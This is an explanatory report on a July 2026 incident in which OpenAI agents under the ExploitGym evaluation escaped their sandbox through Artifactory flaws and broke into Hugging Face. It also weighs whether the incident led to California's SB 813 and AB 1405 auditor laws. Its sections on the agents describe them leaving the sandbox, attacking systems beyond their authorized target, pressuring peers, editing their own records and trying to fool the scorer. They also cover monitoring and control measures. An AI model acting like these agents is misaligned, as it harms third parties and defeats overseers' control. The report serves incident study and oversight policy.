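# The July 2026 OpenAI agent sandbox incident and California's AI auditor laws of September 2026

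## The incident, the laws and the claimed link

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 9 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405). In the same week, researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a rival AI developer, went viral, and US senators were negotiating a federal safety bill. Some commentators traced all of that week's events back to the July incident. That claim can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

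### Agents, sandboxes and tests of hacking ability

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself over many steps. An agent given a programming problem can write code, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the tools in the company's test environment included a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a package installer.

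A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from the internet and other systems. Complete isolation is awkward because programmers constantly download packages, ready-made software that their own code depends on. OpenAI compromised by running its own copy of Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog that stores packages and fetches them from outside, so that agents did not need to contact the internet directly. This left a narrow opening in the sandbox, and the agents eventually got out through it.

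The agents were taking ExploitGym, a published evaluation of hacking ability. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The programmer Willison (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that ExploitGym tests using flaws more than finding them. The agent receives a reported flaw in real software and has to turn it into a working attack. The test has 898 such problems, some from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the paper that introduced it, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best with 157 successes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 120.

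OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement on the incident that it ran ExploitGym without classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous activity, and with models less inclined to refuse. It wanted to know the upper limit of what its models could do, so that it could decide what protections they would need before release. OpenAI uses classifiers to stop its public models from doing high-risk hacking work, and the models themselves may refuse it. With these safeguards in place, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that the safeguards had interfered. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on the sandbox.

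Hugging Face hosts open-source models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). AI developers upload their work to it and download other people's, so an agent looking for the answers to an AI test could reasonably guess that they were there. Hugging Face also runs software that reads the datasets its users upload, so a malicious dataset can be used to attack the company's own machines.

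### The July incident and the September laws

The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype not intended for release. From 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems, which run its live service. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models had escaped and entered Hugging Face's systems, and its technical report in August confirmed this in much more detail. The company describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

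The two laws Newsom signed on 9 September concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria by which California may designate independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405, by assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the state to set up an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered AI audits from then on. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarizes the definition of a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Both statutes add to SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish their safety frameworks and report certain critical safety incidents to the state.

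### Timeline, May 2026 to January 2027

The dates for the agents' activity come from OpenAI's technical report. The dates for events in the last week of September come from *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

- 8 May: An OpenAI agent in a training run tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails.
- 11 May: Researchers from four institutions publish ExploitGym.
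- 26 May: By this date, agents have reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory.
- End of May: By now the Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires third-party audits of AI developers.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity, and staff let the test continue.
- 5 July: OpenAI takes Artifactory offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it.
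- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system of unknown origin.
- 19 July: OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.
- July: The governor of Illinois signs that state's audit law.
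- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the independent evaluator METR publishes its own investigation.
- 30 August: SB 813 completes its passage through the California legislature.
- 9 September: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405.
- 9 September: Fortune (2026) reports Coxon's resignation and a senior Anthropic colleague's public agreement with him.
- 10 September: The news site Semafor reports negotiations on a bipartisan Senate safety bill.
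- 18 September: Newsom orders state agencies to develop AI safety rules.
- 25 September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models.
- 29 September: President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord.
- 18 November: California publishes recommendations for mandatory AI oversight.
- 1 January 2027: SB 813 takes effect.

### Three versions of the claimed link

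The claimed link is the commentators' claim that the July incident led to the events of the signing week, Monday 7 to Friday 11 September, including the two laws. Someone who makes it could be asserting any of the following:

1. Passage: the incident caused the laws to pass. Without it, SB 813 and AB 1405 would have failed, stalled or come out materially different.
2. Receptivity: the incident made the public and politicians receptive to the other events of the week, above all to Coxon's resignation.
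3. Need: the incident shows why laws of this kind are needed.

Passage and receptivity are claims about history, while need is a claim about policy, and either kind can be true without the other. If every California legislator had decided how to vote by June, before the incident, the incident could still be a strong argument for the laws. Legislators frightened by the incident could also pass a law that would have done nothing about it.

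The incident and the bills are easy to conflate because they often appeared in the same coverage. For example, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, titled a podcast episode *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* (an IVO is an independent verification organization). Nothing in the title indicates that one caused the other, though a listener could easily infer it.

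SB 813 cleared the legislature forty days after OpenAI's admission, but this timing is weak evidence that the incident caused its passage, because the bill might already have been on its way. The legislative record is more useful, since it shows how far each bill had got by 21 July, who had voted for it, and whether votes or wording changed afterwards. The incident might also have influenced Newsom's decision even if it made no difference to the legislature, as he had vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill, in 2024.

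Officials' stated reasons are also evidence, though they deserve less weight because a politician signing a bill has an incentive to connect it with the news. The statements made on 9 September are fairly weak support for the claim linking the incident to the laws' passage. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying that "recent incidents reinforce what California has long recognized", which treats the incidents, in the plural, as confirmation of an existing policy. Sen. Jerry McNerney spoke of dangers "we learned" about "just this week", which points to September rather than July. He also credited the governor's expert panel on AI with the underlying recommendation, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Illinois legislature had already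 passed compulsory audits when Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* appeared in May, so a state could get that far without the Hugging Face incident, though this doesn't show that California would have.

The receptivity claim needs different evidence: opinion polls from before and after July, how similar warnings were received in earlier years, and above all what people wrote between OpenAI's admission and Coxon's resignation, before there was a viral event to explain. At the end of July, Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* said the hack had "catalyzed a vibe shift". But the same article mentioned that Anthropic had just disclosed break-ins by its own models at three organizations, so even then the effect of the July incident was hard to separate from that of similar news. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, made the receptivity claim after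 the resignation, comparing public indifference to damp ground that the incident and other AI advances had dried out.

A rival explanation is that public opinion was already turning against data centers. Fortune (2026), analyzing why the resignation spread so far, cited polling and tracking that showed this shift in February and March 2026, months before the incident. Both explanations could be true. People who opposed data centers might already have been hostile to AI companies, and the incident might have given them a reason to take talk of uncontrolled AI seriously. Polls asking specifically about loss of control, one taken in June and another in August, would help show how much each contributed.

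The evidence that the incident influenced politicians is mixed. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) recounts a Semafor report in which people with knowledge of the Senate negotiations said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. If they are right, the July incident contributed at most indirectly, by adding to the resignation's impact. Senator Josh Hawley, however, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack itself, which is much more direct evidence that at least one senator was thinking about the incident.

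The need claim depends on whether existing law left a gap and whether the new laws fill it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the incident to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold, which suggests a gap. Whether an outside assessor would have changed anything is less clear, but OpenAI's own account gives some reason to think so. Its staff investigated the alert of 27 June, traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and a competent outsider with access to its controls might well have asked why they did not.

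SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework, and AB 1405's registration requirement does not begin until 2029. So one could think the July incident showed the need for outside oversight and still doubt that it showed the need for these two laws. Newsom's later steps went further than either law. On 18 September he issued an executive order directing agencies to speed up work on both laws and convening experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state published the resulting proposals, which included compulsory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented them as coming after "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test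 environments. This official statement links escapes to regulation much more clearly than anything Newsom said at the signing, but it concerns measures proposed ten weeks later and is not evidence of why SB 813 and AB 1405 passed.

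## What OpenAI and Hugging Face reported

Hugging Face and OpenAI published their accounts of the incident in stages over six weeks, and OpenAI had to qualify some of its early statements. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, and OpenAI's first post followed on 21 July. On 5 August two OpenAI staff, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI executives first spoke publicly about the incident there. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August with a shorter companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 16 July disclosure is the least detailed of these documents, but it is useful as evidence because Hugging Face did not yet know OpenAI was involved and so had no reason to soften its account for OpenAI's sake.

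### Notes between agents in May and June

The trouble began in training, weeks before the hacking evaluation. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution, attacked Artifactory without success and happened to save a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had a file it needed to upload it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, gradually turning Artifactory into a message board.

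Posting on the board required no hacking, because the agents already had legitimate access to Artifactory. But OpenAI had intended them to work separately, and the board kept one agent's discoveries available to others after its task ended. When agents found a way onto the internet in late May, they could tell others how to do it.

OpenAI was training new research models during these weeks. It began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology built from the Black Hat video. This appears to be the research model that later led the intrusion, and it could read what earlier models had left on the board.

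OpenAI's explanation of the behavior also starts with training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, including methods the designers never intended. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a high reward. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run, it found that agents had probed their surroundings in this way more often as the run went on.

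The evaluation then gave the agents many problems they could not solve honestly. ExploitGym included 198 problems, about 22% of the total, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer than its public products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board and join in.

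### The outage and the missed warnings

Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, which looks worse in light of the full report. The responders had worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent use the board and other agents reach the internet without permission. Yet when the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or its significance.

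People inside OpenAI had noticed the central problem at least twice, but the information did not reach those who needed it either time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as showing that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Failing to act seems to me the more serious charge, because better detection alone would not have fixed it.

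OpenAI's response was reasonable if the outage is treated as an ordinary break-in. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used to gain administrator control, rebuilt Artifactory and reported the flaw to JFrog. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online. They had found another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, and they set up a new message board later that day.

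### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents first obtained internal information from one of Hugging Face's production machines, and about eleven and a half hours later they ran their own commands on one. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters (groups of machines that run its services together).

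By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also took some private data and many credentials, including some for the company's internal messaging. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a software change that never went into the live product. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

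Hugging Face caught the intrusion with an AI system that sorts through security alerts. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because asking to examine attack code looks much like asking to write it. They then used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. They closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

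It is less clear how quickly Hugging Face noticed. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July at the earliest. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday before. Among other improvements, Hugging Face announced that serious alerts would now reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests an alert may have sat unread over the weekend, though the company did not say so.

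### The models involved

Agents running on the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI says the model is similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a few staff used it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One repeated an attack that research agents had already developed, and another copied some private data into a public dataset.

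OpenAI's first description of the research model was misleading. On 21 July the company called it a "pre-release model", which most readers would take to mean a model it planned to release. A week later OpenAI added that the model was a prototype never meant for public release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

The August report says that agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, some of those agents ran on a third model from the same family as Astra, which was then the company's next model. OpenAI stresses that the third model was distinct from Astra and had different later training. The July statement was accurate, as it concerned only Hugging Face, but it left out the third model's involvement, which a reader worried about future products would have wanted to know about.

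OpenAI treats the activity against its own systems as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. That activity peaked on 19 July, when agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

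### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from Hugging Face's public disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert of 19 July showed that agents were attacking OpenAI's systems, but nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which linked the agents to the intrusion fairly conclusively.

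Reuters gave a less flattering account in late July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays Reuters' reporting that OpenAI took several days to grasp its role, which would mean it did so around 18 or 19 July. This is close to OpenAI's own account, in which it noticed the misbehavior on 19 July and understood the connection on 20 July. The accounts differ more on when the companies first spoke. Four people, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that it was on 20 July, three days after the contact OpenAI describes. Both could be right if the earlier message was a routine customer inquiry that never reached the people handling the intrusion, but this is a guess.

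In its first post, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the attack on OpenAI's own network, but the Hugging Face intrusion had been over for six days by then, and OpenAI recognized it only with Hugging Face's help.

The dates that matter most for the claimed link between the incident and the laws are those on which outsiders could learn what had happened. No California legislator could have known before 21 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, unless someone told them privately. The warnings of May and June became public later, at Black Hat and in the technical report, which appeared four days before SB 813 cleared the legislature. OpenAI largely chose this timing itself, since the state took the view that SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. If the incident helped the bill pass, the escape itself probably had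 more influence than the ignored warnings, because news of the warnings had little time to spread.

### Ten weeks or two and a half days

Some accounts wrongly describe a ten-week breach of Hugging Face. The figure probably comes from the Black Hat talk, in which OpenAI traced the incident to a training run that began on 7 May, exactly ten weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure.

The shorter figures come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July. In a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company wrote that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure and that it had recovered about 17,600 of their actions. Those actions ran from 9 to 13 July and included preparation outside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

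| Length | Dates | What happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| About 2½ days | 11–13 July | Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems |
| About 4½ days | 9–13 July | Agents took the actions that Hugging Face recovered |
| Nearly 12 days | 8–19 July | Agents had regained internet access and OpenAI had not begun stopping the test runs |
| Ten weeks | 7 May–16 July | From the start of the training run to Hugging Face's disclosure |

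Some news reports mixed these up. Fortune's account of the Black Hat talk dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to 9 July, two days too early. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that an agent was in the system for two and a half days before the attack, but the attack took place during those days.

A better argument for a long timeline appeared in September in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He and others thought this looked like a search for a way in. OpenAI had already reported that an agent used someone's exposed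 credential on that date to look for a file, but the researchers said the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July incident, and the researchers found no sign that it had succeeded. I see this as ten weeks of warning signs, some at Hugging Face itself, followed by a breach of two and a half days.

### Other companies affected

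OpenAI said Hugging Face was the only outside company whose platform the agents broke into during the July incident. But on 28 July it disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI was also finding a few such accounts from other evaluations, and said it would notify the services' owners.

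The relay was an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the company's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI agreed in its August report, and said the storage account belonged to a user of a service that it called only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that service beyond the use of the account.

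After the report came out, outside researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to activity at RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and to the earlier hijacking of a dormant German website. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realized their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity.

### What OpenAI said it would change

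OpenAI first restricted the models. By 23 July it had reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found another version still in use and shut that down too. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August, before the wider pause of 25 September.

The longer-term plan covers security, monitoring, the models' behavior and incident response. High-risk code now has to run in stronger sandboxes, with separate layers of protection so that one failure does not open a path to the internet. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for stopping, or asking for help, when a task turns out to be impossible.

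The most important change is probably to monitoring. OpenAI already had automated systems that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but had not run them on the evaluations involved in the incident. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Had this rule been in place on 27 June, it should have stopped the test, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and someone has to decide which alerts qualify.

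OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but during its review OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques specifically to recognize the kinds of behavior seen in the incident, so detecting that incident is weak evidence that the monitors would detect a different one. Much of the rest of the plan was unfinished in August. For example, OpenAI was still developing the tools to shut down evaluations across the company and the rules for escalating a warning.

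### What OpenAI's account cannot show

OpenAI was describing its own failure, and it chose what to publish. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report omits the instructions staff gave the agents. If those instructions encouraged the agents to succeed at any cost, or didn't tell them to stay inside the sandbox, their behavior would look rather different. The report also contains no code and very few of the agents' actual messages, though the companion post quotes several.

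The decisions of OpenAI's staff are even harder to judge. The company presents the report as an account of technical lessons and says it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. So the report does not explain why the responders of 27 June thought the test could continue, or who heard about the problem from the team that saw it in May. According to the technical report, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but according to the companion post they "should have".

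Only part of this can be checked against outside evidence. Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion, and the two companies' accounts of those days broadly agree. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated how many agents took part and why, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. That period excludes the warnings of May and June, the outage, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

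OpenAI's view of the cause is also open to dispute. It calls the incident an outlier, the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and concludes that AI models have become much more capable attackers. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, argues that the incident was mainly an operational failure, because OpenAI put models trained to find security flaws into a sandbox that was not built for hostile code and had a shared service that every agent could reach. I think Horatau is right about the sandbox, and the events of May and June in OpenAI's own chronology make "unexpected" hard to accept. But poor management at OpenAI does not explain how the agents found several previously unknown flaws in more than one company's software.

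## What outside investigators found

The fullest outside account of the agents' behavior, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It describes how many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, how they organized it and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and how they behave, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. But OpenAI drew partly on their work when writing it, so where the two documents agree, they are not always independent evidence.

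### Six days at OpenAI

By 24 July, other AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions the day before, saying the company was still investigating.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood answer seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The scope excluded how training had produced the behavior, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

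OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. They read only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July. A transcript records one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's premises. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, received about 200 more, and wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. Before the last visit, OpenAI repeated one of their checks and found that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then gave them a much larger set, chosen by a simple text search, which brought the total to about 1,300 unredacted transcripts.

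METR took no payment, but the investigators used OpenAI's models for free, a benefit they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. The investigators say they flagged in the text everything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

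### 1,200 agents on a message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when it restarted ExploitGym in July. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figure of 1,200 is close to the 1,196 transcripts that the text search for board activity found. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. It also includes agents that helped the attack by, for instance, searching online for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so some of the 700 may never have connected to Hugging Face's servers. The board also held about 1.2 million raw entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split to fit its length limit.

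The board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, which let it work for longer, and the first agent passed on its notes. The second agent became the main organizer of the agents' efforts to cheat on the test. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it.

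The agents quickly developed rules for working together. They could veto a plan or ask others to hold off from using a shared system. Two of them separately thought of a personal mailbox. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

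To help the group, several agents that were running out of budget, or thought they had already spoiled their score, also agreed to experiments that were likely to make them fail. Others pressured those that hesitated. A lone agent could not have learned much this way, because its run ended when it submitted an answer. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to beat the test, and it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

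### Clues about the scorer

The investigators found that getting the answers to the test was only part of the agents' goal, and for most agents probably the smaller part. Early coverage had assumed that the agents wanted the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, for example, described the goal as stealing solutions.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it has broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have had a perfect score just by submitting these. But they thought the flags were useless on their own, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded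 that the scorer would check.

Hundreds of agents set out to get a deception past a check that did not exist. They broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs, or the scorer's code, would show how the scoring worked. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said that even she was surprised by "how obsessively and in how much detail" the agents thought about it.

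The evidence for this motive comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the reasons in each transcript and could assign more than one label to an agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
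| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. These percentages are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully and an agent might have sought another agent's records for either purpose. The ranking is plausible, since agents already had the flags and many were sure their tasks were impossible.

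Many of ExploitGym's tasks really were impossible, though its creators did not intend this. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the flaw that the agent is told to use, but only 22% of the problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model. If both figures are right, OpenAI's models must have passed some of the impossible tasks by another route, so they may have had some success with cheating before July.

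An agent's motive affects what would stop it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to interpret such incidents, imagines a company catching its model deleting code that monitors it. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way around it. The OpenAI agents were confused about the scorer but mostly understood what they were allowed to do.

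For this reason Cotra told Axios that relying only on better sandboxes was a "losing battle", since agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. This is a fair reply to Horatau's view that the incident was mainly an operational failure, but it doesn't show that Horatau was wrong about July. The agents found one another through a shared package store, and without it they would have struggled much more to organize anything, whatever their motives.

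### What the agents knew

The investigators partly filled a gap in OpenAI's technical report by describing the instructions its staff gave the agents. Staff clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. So OpenAI had not told the agents to succeed by any means. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The investigators could not pursue this because training was out of scope.

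Agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were exceeding their task, so they can say that this awareness was common but not how common.

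Agents that raised ethical concerns usually carried on, but occasionally the concerns changed what they did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. The same agent had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

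No agent alerted a human. GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for agents that had tried or considered it, and the investigators accepted only three to six examples of an agent considering it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had nobody to report to. There may have been no obvious channel, but they did not look for one, even though other agents on the same board were gaining access to another company's servers. A few took their concerns to the message board instead, treating it as the authority.

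The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. The investigators warned that their search could have missed a few more serious cases.

### How far the analysis can be trusted

Three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that AI models process). They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check.

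The analysis agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis agent did not plainly say that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Some of the agents under investigation had altered parts of their own records. The changes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out others.

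*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treated the investigation as a test of the idea that people will be able to use AI to counter rogue AI, and judged that it "came up short". Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". But the investigators also said they could not have done it in the time available without AI, and that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, so the deadline was at least as much of a problem as the tool. Repeating the key searches with another company's model would have been a useful check, since that model would have been less likely to favor OpenAI's agents.

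The findings about scale are the most reliable. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to its author. They traced 93 to a specific action in a transcript and another six to an agent in their set, so they were probably missing very few of the agents that used the board. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. The findings about motives and attitudes are weaker because they depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment. The study contains almost nothing about OpenAI's own conduct, including the missed warnings of May and June, which matter most to anyone asking whether an outside auditor could have prevented the attack.

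### Whether the agents went "rogue"

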